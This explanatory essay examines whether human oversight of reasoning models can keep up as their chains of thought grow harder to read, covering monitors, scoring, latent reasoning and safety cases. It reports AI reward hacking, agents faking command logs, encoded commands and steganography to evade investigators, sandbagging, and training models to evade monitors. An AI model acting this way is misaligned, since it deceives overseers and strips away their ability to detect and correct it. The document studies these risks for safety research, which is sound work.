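# Whether human oversight can keep up as AI reasoning becomes harder to read

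## How reasoning models are trained and how people oversee them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes working notes, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and most leading AI systems now work the same way. Developers wanted the notes because they make models better at hard problems, but reading them also often reveals whether a model cheated on a test or is about to do something its users would object to.

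Much AI oversight now depends on reading the notes a model writes as it reasons. This works only while people, or other AI systems working for them, can follow the notes, and while the notes are related to what the model then does. Current training methods don't directly reward either. The people who build and test these systems disagree about whether oversight can hold up if the notes become harder to read or stop containing the reasoning at all, and much of that dispute depends on how the training works.

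### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs.

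Each time the model runs, it passes the text, as long lists of numbers, through a fixed stack of layers. The layers' computations depend on the model's weights, which are the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two broad stages in which developers set the weights. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content produces a base model with broad general knowledge. Post-training then adjusts the weights for particular uses, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others.

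A single run can do only a limited amount of work because the stack has a fixed height. But anything the model writes becomes input to every later run, so it can use the text as scratch paper. Researchers first took advantage of this by adding "Let's think step by step" or a few worked examples to the prompt, which led models to write out intermediate steps and get more answers right. Developers go further with reasoning models by training them to write such steps at length without being asked.

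The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it meets a grinder, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and followed the answer with a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its chain of thought, compared them, and gave the right answer, a coffee bean. The order of the text matters here. The sugar-cube justification came after the answer, so it cannot have helped to produce it. The list of candidates came before, so it could have. (Only "could": text that comes before an answer does not always shape it.)

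### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct or successful result and does not grade the reasoning behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a reward with two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. They placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. They also skipped the usual first step of training on worked examples, because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. These chains of thought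 were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Developers can train a model on mathematics problems using an answer key, but to practise software engineering or office work, the model needs somewhere to act. Developers therefore build synthetic environments, which are artificial settings, such as a simulated codebase or computer desktop, where the model attempts tasks and software scores it. An environment for office work might contain local imitations of real programs, with made-up files and databases, that the developer can reset after every attempt.

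*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its MiMo models, gives enough detail to follow one task from start to finish. The task involves a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. On Windows, certain file imports broke because pytest converted file paths to lower case.

For repair tasks like this one, Xiaomi collects pairs of bug reports and fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub. The bug report becomes the prompt, and the environment is a copy of the code from just before the fix. Xiaomi removes later versions of the code and blocks network access so that the model cannot look up the answer. The score comes from unit tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves. Some tests must fail before the fix and pass after it, while others must pass both times to show that the repair broke nothing else. Xiaomi runs each set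 eight more times to remove tests with inconsistent results.

The model then makes 16 independent attempts at the task. In each one, it repeatedly writes reasoning, issues a command (such as opening a file or running a test) and reads the result. Attempts average between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

When an attempt ends, the tests run. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts pass, so that the average reward is 0.25. The training software compares each attempt with that average:

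advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75, and each failing one −0.25. (Guo and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes these figures to about 1.73 and −0.58.) If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, the model learns nothing from the group, and Xiaomi's software discards the group.

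The last step is the weight update, in which the software changes the weights slightly so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. The most important detail for oversight is that, in the basic scheme, every token in an attempt carries the same advantage. The tokens of the chain of thought therefore get the same credit as the tokens of the repair, whatever their wording. Training reinforces a garbled note in a passing attempt as strongly as a clear one, and it discourages a clear note in a failed attempt. The test score doesn't encourage plain English, though it doesn't obviously discourage it either.

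The pytest task also shows why it is useful to read the notes. In one recorded attempt, the model wrote that it would check the changelog or GitHub for a more recent fix. It then installed a newer release of pytest and inspected the corrected code. Copying a published fix can satisfy every test, so an overseer who looked only at the score would see a success. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting the environment or the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The commands would also have revealed this hack, but the model wrote down its purpose before running them.

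The reward now rarely depends on the test result alone. Xiaomi takes points off successful attempts that run longer than a reference length, and for some tasks it multiplies the test result by two scores from an AI grader, one for the quality of the code and one for how the model worked. *Agent World Model* (2026), which concerns agents that use software tools, describes giving a reward of −1 and ending the attempt immediately whenever the model issues a malformed command. In *SETA* (2026), whose agents work at a command line, a model earns credit for the fraction of tests it passes, plus a bonus for passing them all. That change raised the share of tasks with a usable learning signal from 49% to 86%. Of these additions, the length penalty affects the chain of thought most directly, because the reasoning counts towards the length. A grader that looks at how the model worked may also affect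 it.

### Oversight in theory and in practice

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of aligning a model's training when human attention is limited, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the challenge of overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a job requires. The term now covers methods meant to let weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise more capable systems.

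*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes several oversight protocols. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Iterated amplification uses answers to easier subquestions to build a training signal for a hard question. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Researchers have studied all three and made some progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

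Companies and governments practise a more modest kind of oversight today. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties, and divide it into auditing, monitoring and investigation. Auditors examine a model before release, for instance by giving a coding agent an easy chance to cheat and seeing whether it does. Monitoring takes place while the model trains or works. Investigators reconstruct incidents afterwards. In a footnote to a summary of the report, Taylor concedes that this is a weaker notion than scalable oversight, which concerns whether the techniques could become robust enough to train superhuman systems. An overseer who cannot tell whether a 10,000-line program is correct would fail at scalable oversight, but might still catch the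 model deleting a test it could not pass.

Chains of thought are useful for all three activities, but people read very few of them. A single training step of MiMo-V2.6 covers 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts. These contain between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens, some of which are command output rather than reasoning. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 135,000 hours, or 67 years of full-time work, to read 2.7 billion tokens.

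A monitor is a person or, more often, an AI model that reads another model's reasoning, actions or both and flags problems. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and outside institutes, describes what a developer can do after a flag: block the response, substitute a safer action, or review the case in more depth.

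People are mostly involved in that last option, and even the flagged attempts can be more than they can read. Xiaomi's confirmed cases of reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout its final run. But 2% of 25,000 attempts is 500, each as long as a novel, and the next step brings another batch. For many of its coding tasks, Xiaomi had the AI grader reset the reward to zero when it confirmed a hack. *Comprehension Audits* notes that there is no literature on scaling human oversight in particular to large volumes of AI output. For now, much of what is called human oversight consists of people deciding which monitors to trust and checking some of what those monitors flag.

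### Legibility, faithfulness, necessity and monitorability

People who disagree about chains of thought are sometimes talking about different properties of them.

Legibility is how easily a reader can understand the text. Suppose a model planning a delivery route writes "dpt > N3, br clsd, so N7, +4 ok". A dispatcher might work out that a bridge is closed and that the detour adds four minutes. Most other readers couldn't, so the note is barely legible, though it may be entirely accurate.

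Faithfulness is how accurately a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Suppose a model screens loan applications and explains each refusal clearly in terms of income and debt. An auditor changes only the applicant's postcode, and the refusal becomes an approval. The explanation was readable but unfaithful, because it left out a factor that decided the outcome.

A chain of thought is necessary when the model cannot do the task without it. A model asked for the capital of France may write two paragraphs of European history, but it would have answered "Paris" without them. If a model asked to timetable forty exams so that no student has two at once fails whenever it has to answer straight away, it needs the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a mere propensity to think out loud, and the optimistic view of oversight depends heavily on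 necessity. Necessary text can still be unreadable, since the model might write out its timetable in a code of its own.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from the evidence it sees. For example, an agent that books business travel might produce a page of muddled half-sentences that misrepresents why it chose a hotel but includes "use director's card, she never checks". A monitor reading that page would detect the misuse of a payment card but get the reason for choosing the hotel wrong. A chain of thought can therefore be monitorable for a particular property even if it scores badly on legibility and faithfulness. Conversely, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) finds that a chain of thought can be necessary for a task and still give a monitor too little evidence.

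Researchers disagree somewhat about whether monitorability depends only on the model being observed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says it also depends on the monitor, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats it as intrinsic to the observed model, whatever the monitor's abilities. OpenAI's usage fits the practice better, because every measurement uses a particular monitor, and a more capable one will often extract more from the same text. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to use the same monitor for both, or differences in the results may come from the monitors.

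### Scoring a monitor

A common score for monitorability is g-mean², which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025. It combines two rates. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it lets through. In its simple form:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating attempts and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flipping a coin for each case gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags everything catches every cheat and clears nobody, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that never flags anything scores 0 as well. (The name comes from the geometric mean, the square root of the product. Squaring it removes the root.)

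Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for g-mean². If 2% of attempts involve cheating, a monitor that never raises a flag is right 98% of the time. The detection rate alone misleads in the other direction because it ignores false alarms. In one setting of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), the detection rate rose by 11 points, but g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because extra false alarms largely offset the gain.

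The score doesn't show how much work reviewers would have. If the 0.72 monitor checked 25,000 attempts, 500 of them cheats, it would flag 450 of the cheats and 4,900 of the 24,500 honest attempts, so about one flag in twelve would be correct. That may be unworkable if a person has to read every flagged attempt, but acceptable if the developer can have the model try again, a use that Korbak and colleagues suggest for monitors with many false alarms.

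Many tests of monitorability need a longer version of the formula. In these tests a researcher plants a cue in the prompt, say a remark that a professor favours answer B, and the monitor has to judge from the chain of thought whether the cue influenced the answer. For any single answer nobody knows the truth, because the model might have chosen B anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the workaround, which also comes from Guan and colleagues. Suppose that the model picks B 20% of the time without the cue and 80% of the time with it. Then at least (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 75% of the B answers given with the cue are due to it, and a useful monitor should flag at least that share of them. There are also two kinds of innocent case, prompts without a cue and prompts where the model did not give the cued answer, and the formula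 takes the geometric mean of their true negative rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × √(true negative rate without cue × true negative rate with cue not followed)

This stops a monitor from scoring well merely by staying quiet when there is no cue to find.

A good monitoring score applies only to the model and monitor tested, at the time of the test. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute's overview of *Loss of Oversight*, judges that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but rely on properties, such as readable reasoning, that may not last. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its documentation recorded "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack. Monitors are also becoming more capable, and researchers are developing ways to oversee models without reading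 their reasoning. It is unclear whether oversight can improve as fast as the evidence it relies on gets worse.

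## The case that oversight will fall behind

Reasoning models write in English because they learned from text that people wrote, so overseers got something they could read more or less for free. People who expect oversight to fall behind start from how easily that arrangement could end. They rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but it comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Models reason in readable text because of how developers now build them, and developers could build them differently.
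2. Training rewards results, so it does nothing to keep the text readable or to keep the reasoning in the text.
3. Text is a narrow channel, and a model that could pass its internal numbers forward directly would have more to work with.
4. AI companies compete, and they adopt whatever makes models more capable or cheaper.
5. The methods that could replace reading the chain of thought are immature.

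Conclusion: as models become more capable, people will get worse at detecting what those models do wrong.

### Why readable reasoning might not last

Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, puts the current situation down to luck and gives two reasons why it has worked. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, have to write down intermediate steps to solve hard problems. Models have also been bad at leaving information out of those steps, even on instruction. He lists four things that could spoil this: drift away from legible English, training pressure on the text itself, indirect pressure on it, and a move to latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers and leaves no text. (Indirect pressure might arise if a developer penalised suspicious-sounding final answers and the habit of avoiding them spread to the reasoning.)

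The premise about rewards is weaker than it first looks, because OpenAI's optimism about monitoring rests on it too. If the reward ignores wording, nothing keeps the text in plain English when stranger or shorter text works just as well, and there is some evidence of such drift. But Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that if a developer rewards only outcomes and never supervises the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. The pessimist therefore needs to show that drift or indirect pressure damages monitoring enough to matter.

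Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. But he reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons.

One reason to expect oversight to fall behind is that models now work in more complicated settings, where they mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has tried to keep a rule against supervising the reasoning. It hid the chain of thought of its early model o1-preview from users, mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up. But a developer has to supervise many of the messages. If an agent works out a plan in a note to another agent, and the developer penalises notes that look bad, the developer is training the model on how its plans look, which the rule was meant to prevent.

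Pachocki's second reason is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. That undermines Korbak's observation that they struggle to leave things out of their reasoning. The third is that better pre-training has made models much more capable when they write no reasoning at all, so a monitor can miss work that an earlier model would have had to write out.

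None of these reasons requires a new architecture, so if Pachocki is right, oversight could deteriorate even if every company kept its models reasoning in text. The pessimistic case could then hold even if its premise about narrow channels is false. But he calls the problems "not necessarily insurmountable" and hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activations. He expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

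His account is more credible because he has access to OpenAI's internal evaluations and it isn't in OpenAI's interest to say that its main safety check is getting weaker. But blaming general progress is more comfortable for the company than blaming its own design choices. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the release of GPT-6 Astra, argues that monitorability fell by more than the trend in capabilities would predict, so something else must have changed. It adds that everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong, because a company can reverse a bad design choice but may have nothing to reverse if greater capability alone makes models harder to monitor.

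### How narrow is text?

Each run of a model adds only one token to the text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the choice of one conveys at most

log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits

and it conveys that much only if all the tokens were equally likely. Real text is far more predictable. A token that had a 90% chance of coming next carries about 0.15 bits.

Just before the model produces the token, the top of its stack of layers holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. If there are 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the raw capacity of the vector is

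10,000 × 16 = 160,000 bits

or about 9,000 times the maximum for a token. A model that fed this vector back into itself, instead of the token, would be using what researchers have nicknamed neuralese.

Suppose a model debugging a program computes that the fault is probably in the parser but might be in the cache, and that the cache would be quicker to rule out. If the next word it writes is "parser", the text leaves out the rest of that judgement unless the model writes more, whereas the model's internal vector could hold all of it at once.

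But 9,000 is a poor estimate of what a model would gain. Small changes in a number often make no difference to later layers, so many of its 16 bits are effectively noise. The numbers are also partly redundant, because some help to predict others. If the vector held only as much information as 1,000 independent numbers with 4 useful bits each (figures chosen for illustration), it would hold 4,000 bits, about 230 times the maximum for a token. Stored information is also useless unless another part of the network has learned to read it. Models learn to read and write English in pre-training, but they would have to learn a private code of vectors from scratch.

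Counting bits also misses the more basic point that the vector contains no new information in the strict sense. It is the result of a fixed calculation on the text so far, so anyone with the weights and the text could compute it again. It is useful to the model because it saves computation.

Standard models already pass much of their intermediate work forward without writing it out. As a model processes a new token, each layer can look up numbers that the layer below computed for earlier tokens. But the top layer's results can only get back to the bottom layer as a written token. Having to pass results through text therefore restricts a model most when a problem needs a long series of steps that each depend on the full result of the one before. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of this limit. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial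 depth* describes its own version as a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words.

The narrow-channel premise is more convincing as a claim about depth. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* includes the argument that neuralese is strictly more powerful than a written chain of thought "in the limit of capabilities". That is plausible, since a model with both could still use text whenever text worked better. But the same list includes the objection that researchers had put significant effort into neuralese and still had no version that worked at scale. Neuralese could be better in the limit, and companies might still not find it worth building next year.

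One obstacle to latent reasoning has been that it makes training less efficient. During pre-training, a standard model can process every token of a document at once, because the document already exists. A model that feeds its vectors forward must process it largely one token at a time, which wastes hardware designed for parallel work. In reinforcement learning, though, even a standard model has to write its attempts one token at a time. As developers devote a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the training disadvantage of latent reasoning shrinks.

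### Competition and the AI 2027 forecast

If latent reasoning became cheaper or better, a company that refused to use it would bear all of the commercial disadvantage, while everyone would share the safety benefit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that "technical and commercial pressures" could end the view into models' reasoning that chains of thought provide. OpenAI's Astra gives some idea of how this might happen. It uses recurrent depth, which passes the same text through some of the model's layers several times, and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the technique can make models considerably more efficient.

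OpenAI has so far used the technique sparingly. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a statement by Pachocki that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is some evidence against the idea that companies adopt whatever works, although deeper models might have been too hard to train.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, dates the switch to March 2027. That month, a fictional company called OpenBrain, with the help of thousands of automated researchers, supplements its AI's written scratchpad with a "higher-bandwidth thought process", which the scenario calls neuralese recurrence and memory. The date comes from a detailed story rather than a measured trend. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first took the news about Astra as a sign that events were moving faster than the scenario had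 forecast, then welcomed Pachocki's clarification and called the increase in opaque depth minor.

Larsen's first reaction explains why the date matters so much to people who expect AI to advance quickly. He had thought that advanced systems would probably be misaligned, but that their chains of thought would provide plenty of evidence of it, making companies and governments more likely to respond reasonably. Without that evidence, a government might have to act on what specialists say about patterns in a model's activations.

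Ryan Greenblatt, whom Gizmodo identifies as chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that Astra's reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this judgment was conditional on the report being true. Greenblatt was most concerned about what he saw as the natural next step, which was to scale up the hidden reasoning until a model did almost all of its thinking that way. He thought this would very likely make the chain of thought useless for oversight.

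Greenblatt's examples came from an investigation he had led into a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and even with them struggled to understand so many agents. Some of the agents had also faked records of the commands they issued. Greenblatt described how agents with extensive latent reasoning could take this further. An agent could issue a harmless-looking command with the real one encoded in it. Software the agent had set up would then run the real command and hide the result in a harmless-looking output. An investigator would have a false record of the agent's actions and no written plan to check it against.

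### What *Loss of Oversight* found

*Loss of Oversight* gives the broadest survey of these risks. Jordan Taylor, the lead author, and four colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading AI companies, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, some of which don't involve the chain of thought. For example, models may recognise tests and behave differently during them, or future systems may store memories as vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions.

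The report rates each pathway for likelihood and severity. Its likelihood scale comes from British intelligence assessment and ties words to probabilities. As Taylor explains, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the listed severity before AI research and development is fully automated. Severity, rated from low to extremely high, is how badly a pathway would damage its own channel of oversight if it arose. "Extremely high" means the channel would be substantially compromised with no clear fallback. These ratings are judgements and do not cover substantially superhuman systems.

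The report describes each pathway as uncertain and bases its conclusion on all of them together, so the number of pathways matters. If five pathways each had a 30% chance of occurring and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 83%. But if all five had the same cause, it could be as low as 30%. More capable models probably drive several of the report's pathways, so twenty pathways are less alarming than twenty separate risks would be. However, a common cause could also make things worse by damaging several channels at the same time.

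The report also supports the premise that the substitutes are immature. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, but it works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. White-box methods examine a model's internal activations. Some simple ones are already in use, but more advanced ones are not ready for broad safety-critical work. Attempts to train models to be honest about their own behaviour are mostly at an early stage.

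The experts disagreed about several things that the pessimistic case needs. UK AISI lists four:

- whether latent reasoning architectures will take over
- whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm
- whether misbehaviour in staged test scenarios is meaningful evidence
- whether a model trained to support oversight will still do so in real use

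Taylor also raises a dispute about how far models will develop concepts that people don't share, and how that would affect oversight. He thinks overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things today, but that the overseers may be "playing on easy-mode".

### Getting worse, or failing

The moderate conclusion is that oversight will get worse unless someone acts. *Loss of Oversight* finds the foundations of current oversight "likely to erode, absent effective intervention" and recommends interventions. Pachocki holds a similar view and wants governments or other bodies to mandate safety standards. The moderate claim requires only that current oversight erodes somewhat and that substitutes are developed with some delay.

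In the strong version of this case, oversight fails, meaning that developers lose the ability to detect serious misbehaviour in time despite their efforts to keep it. This version needs stronger premises. Companies would have to adopt unreadable reasoning despite the warnings, or lose readable reasoning in some other way. Substitutes for readable reasoning would also have to remain inadequate or fail together with the chain of thought.

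Many statements that sound like the strong claim are only about chains of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* records an exchange in which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called strategies that depend on keeping chains of thought legible "definitely doomed". He wanted efforts to make models understandable to go well beyond the chain of thought, so he wasn't predicting the end of oversight. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break something useful before there is a replacement. Both could be right, since a temporary method can still be worth protecting. The evidence so far supports the moderate claim well, and nobody has ruled out the strong one.

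### Which premises can researchers test?

Researchers with enough access could check predictions that follow from several of the premises. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and have outsiders verify the figures. A steady rise would show that the architectural reason for models to write out their reasoning was disappearing.

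The proposal also includes a comparison of what models can do without written reasoning and what they can do overall. If a new design improves performance without written reasoning by much more than past gains in overall performance would predict, the design is probably responsible. This comparison could also help settle whether Astra became harder to monitor because of its general capability or because of something else OpenAI changed.

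Redwood Research proposes stress tests to study the effects of training. A model does an ordinary task while covertly pursuing a harmful side task, and a monitor tries to catch it. Testers first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor, and perhaps train it heavily to do so. Running the tests on versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training had made evasion easier.

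Researchers can test the substitutes for reading the chain of thought by giving auditors a model with a deliberately planted flaw and asking them to find and explain it. If auditors did as well without the chain of thought as with it, that would weaken the premise that the substitutes are immature. Researchers can also test the practical form of the narrow-channel premise by training text-based and latent models with the same computing power and comparing them, but no experiment can settle what happens "in the limit".

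Competition is the hardest premise to test, because it concerns what companies will do under pressures they haven't yet faced. Redwood Research wants them to disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to architectures that allow more latent reasoning, which would give some warning. The best evidence against the premise would be a company giving up a large, proven gain in performance to keep its models' reasoning readable.

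## The case that oversight can keep up

People who think oversight can keep up give two reasons. Some expect models to continue reasoning in readable text whenever they attempt anything difficult enough to be very dangerous. Others think overseers shouldn't rely on that text at all, because they can watch what a model does and examine its internal activations. The two groups would spend a safety budget differently, and some evidence for one view counts against the other.

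### Why hard reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues start from the harms that worry them most, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers without anyone noticing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Harms this severe usually take a lot of planning.
2. Planning needs working memory, which is somewhere to keep intermediate results and build on them.
3. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any long enough series of steps must use the chain of thought as working memory.
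4. Models learned to write from human text, so by default people can understand what they write there.

If all four are right, a monitor can read at least some of the reasoning behind the worst harms.

The claim about layers is that a model can take only a limited number of reasoning steps in sequence before it has to write down an intermediate result. For example, if each clue in a treasure hunt gives the location of the next, and each layer of a 60-layer model can follow one clue, the model can follow only 60 clues in sequence before it has to write down its progress, even though it can take in a thousand at once. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because it adds no layers.

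Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They treat a model as a circuit of very simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and look for the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through anything a person could read. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, they calculate that

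opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(length of text in tokens)

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. At the model's maximum length, the depth is 11,662 steps. If the model passed its internal vectors forward instead of tokens, each hidden step would add roughly another 11,662 to the depth, and a hundred of them would take it past a million.

Eleven thousand steps leave less room for plotting than they may seem to, because each is only a step of arithmetic. By Redwood Research's slightly different count, a single layer of a fairly ordinary model uses about 80 of them. It also found that no open-weight model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000, and that depth had grown slowly in recent years. So the architectural part of the argument still holds for those models, and probably for most closed ones, although outsiders can't check those.

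Low depth limits how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but it doesn't guarantee that the writing makes sense. Redwood Research designed its measure to ignore what reinforcement learning does to the text.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile in their paper's title, and they acknowledge its gaps. The chain of thought might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning is an open question, and fewer will as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. For example, an agent that already has the password to a hospital's database doesn't need a clever plan to wipe it. They also don't know how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much comes from a habit that future models could drop.

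### Will people be able to read it?

During pre-training, a model learns what words mean by predicting how people use them. When it later writes out its reasoning, the easiest approach is to use words in roughly the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is why chains of thought are still fairly easy to interpret, though they warn that this could change if developers greatly scale up reasoning training.

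Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, gives two more reasons to expect limited drift. Developers typically penalise a model during reinforcement learning for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The model also has to write final answers that people understand, so developing a second language for its reasoning would be inefficient. But he points out that a penalty on unusual wording could encourage steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary-looking text.

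Some chains of thought already look odd, but optimists think much of this can be explained. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, drops verbs and spaces and shortens names as it works through a long puzzle. It is most likely imitating the hurried notes of people who type Chinese by sound on an English keyboard, and a patient reader can usually work out what such notes mean. The model sometimes replaces a Chinese character with a wrong one that has the same pronunciation, which is a typical slip for people typing this way. DeepSeek penalised long reasoning, which might have led the model to invent a compressed language, but the shorthand often saves no tokens. "Dog" is one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two, and restoring the full words in one passage of 92 tokens reduced it to 89.

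This is good evidence against a new language in the cases it covers. It is less reassuring in general, because people's private notes can be unreadable too, and text can drift without becoming more efficient. OpenAI's o3 repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" for no apparent reason. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also reports that QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero models often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving coherent answers.

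Optimists reply that o3 is an old model and that newer ones mostly write more clearly. Many do seem to, but OpenAI's later GPT-5.3-Codex put more non-English words into its reasoning than GPT-5 did. It is also hard to know why a model writes clearly. Anthropic's Claude models are among the most readable, but *Astra is hard to monitor* mentions that Anthropic accidentally trained some of them on their chains of thought. If that training made their reasoning clear, they are weak evidence of how clearly models write when developers don't train on the chain of thought.

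### Schulz's two-part safety case

A developer makes a safety case by setting out, step by step, why its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. So far, companies have mostly argued that their models simply aren't capable of causing one. Schulz expects that argument to stop working as models improve, and proposes replacing it with two claims:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't cause the catastrophe.
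2. If the chain of thought makes the model capable of it, a monitor will detect the dangerous reasoning there.

For a model that might try to escape from its developer's servers, the developer would first show that the model can't escape without written reasoning, and then that it can't plan an escape in writing without a monitor noticing.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't require the chain of thought to be a faithful account of everything the model does. Suppose a model gets the answer to an algebra problem immediately, then writes a page of working that played no part in getting it. The working is unfaithful, but that has no bearing on whether the model can escape. The model can even do some reasoning in its activations, as long as it can't do enough there to be dangerous.

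The developer could get the first claim wrong in either direction. If testers only switch off the chain of thought, the model may reason in its reply instead, and they will overestimate what it can do without text. They may also underestimate it if they test without filler tokens, because even meaningless tokens can help a model by giving it more room to compute in parallel.

Schulz favours testing the second claim with a method from Emmons and colleagues, in which testers give the model more and more help in evading the monitor. They tell the model how the monitor works, suggest ways to hide its reasoning, let it plan in private, search automatically for better prompts and finally train it against the monitor. Schulz thinks a model meant for wide release should fail to evade the monitor even with all the help a prompt can provide, because the model will probably come across descriptions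 of these tricks anyway, including in the research papers that test them.

Training is harder to deal with, because enough reinforcement learning against a monitor produced complete evasion. A developer would have to show that its normal training had exerted much less pressure to evade than that, and nobody has a rigorous way to make the comparison.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is also a problem. Both of Schulz's claims depend on tests of what a model can do when it tries, so a model that sandbags could make both look true when neither is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection when evaluators pushed it to evade monitoring. It is somewhat reassuring that the evaluators had to push it, but at least one model can already do this.

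### What if the notes look innocent?

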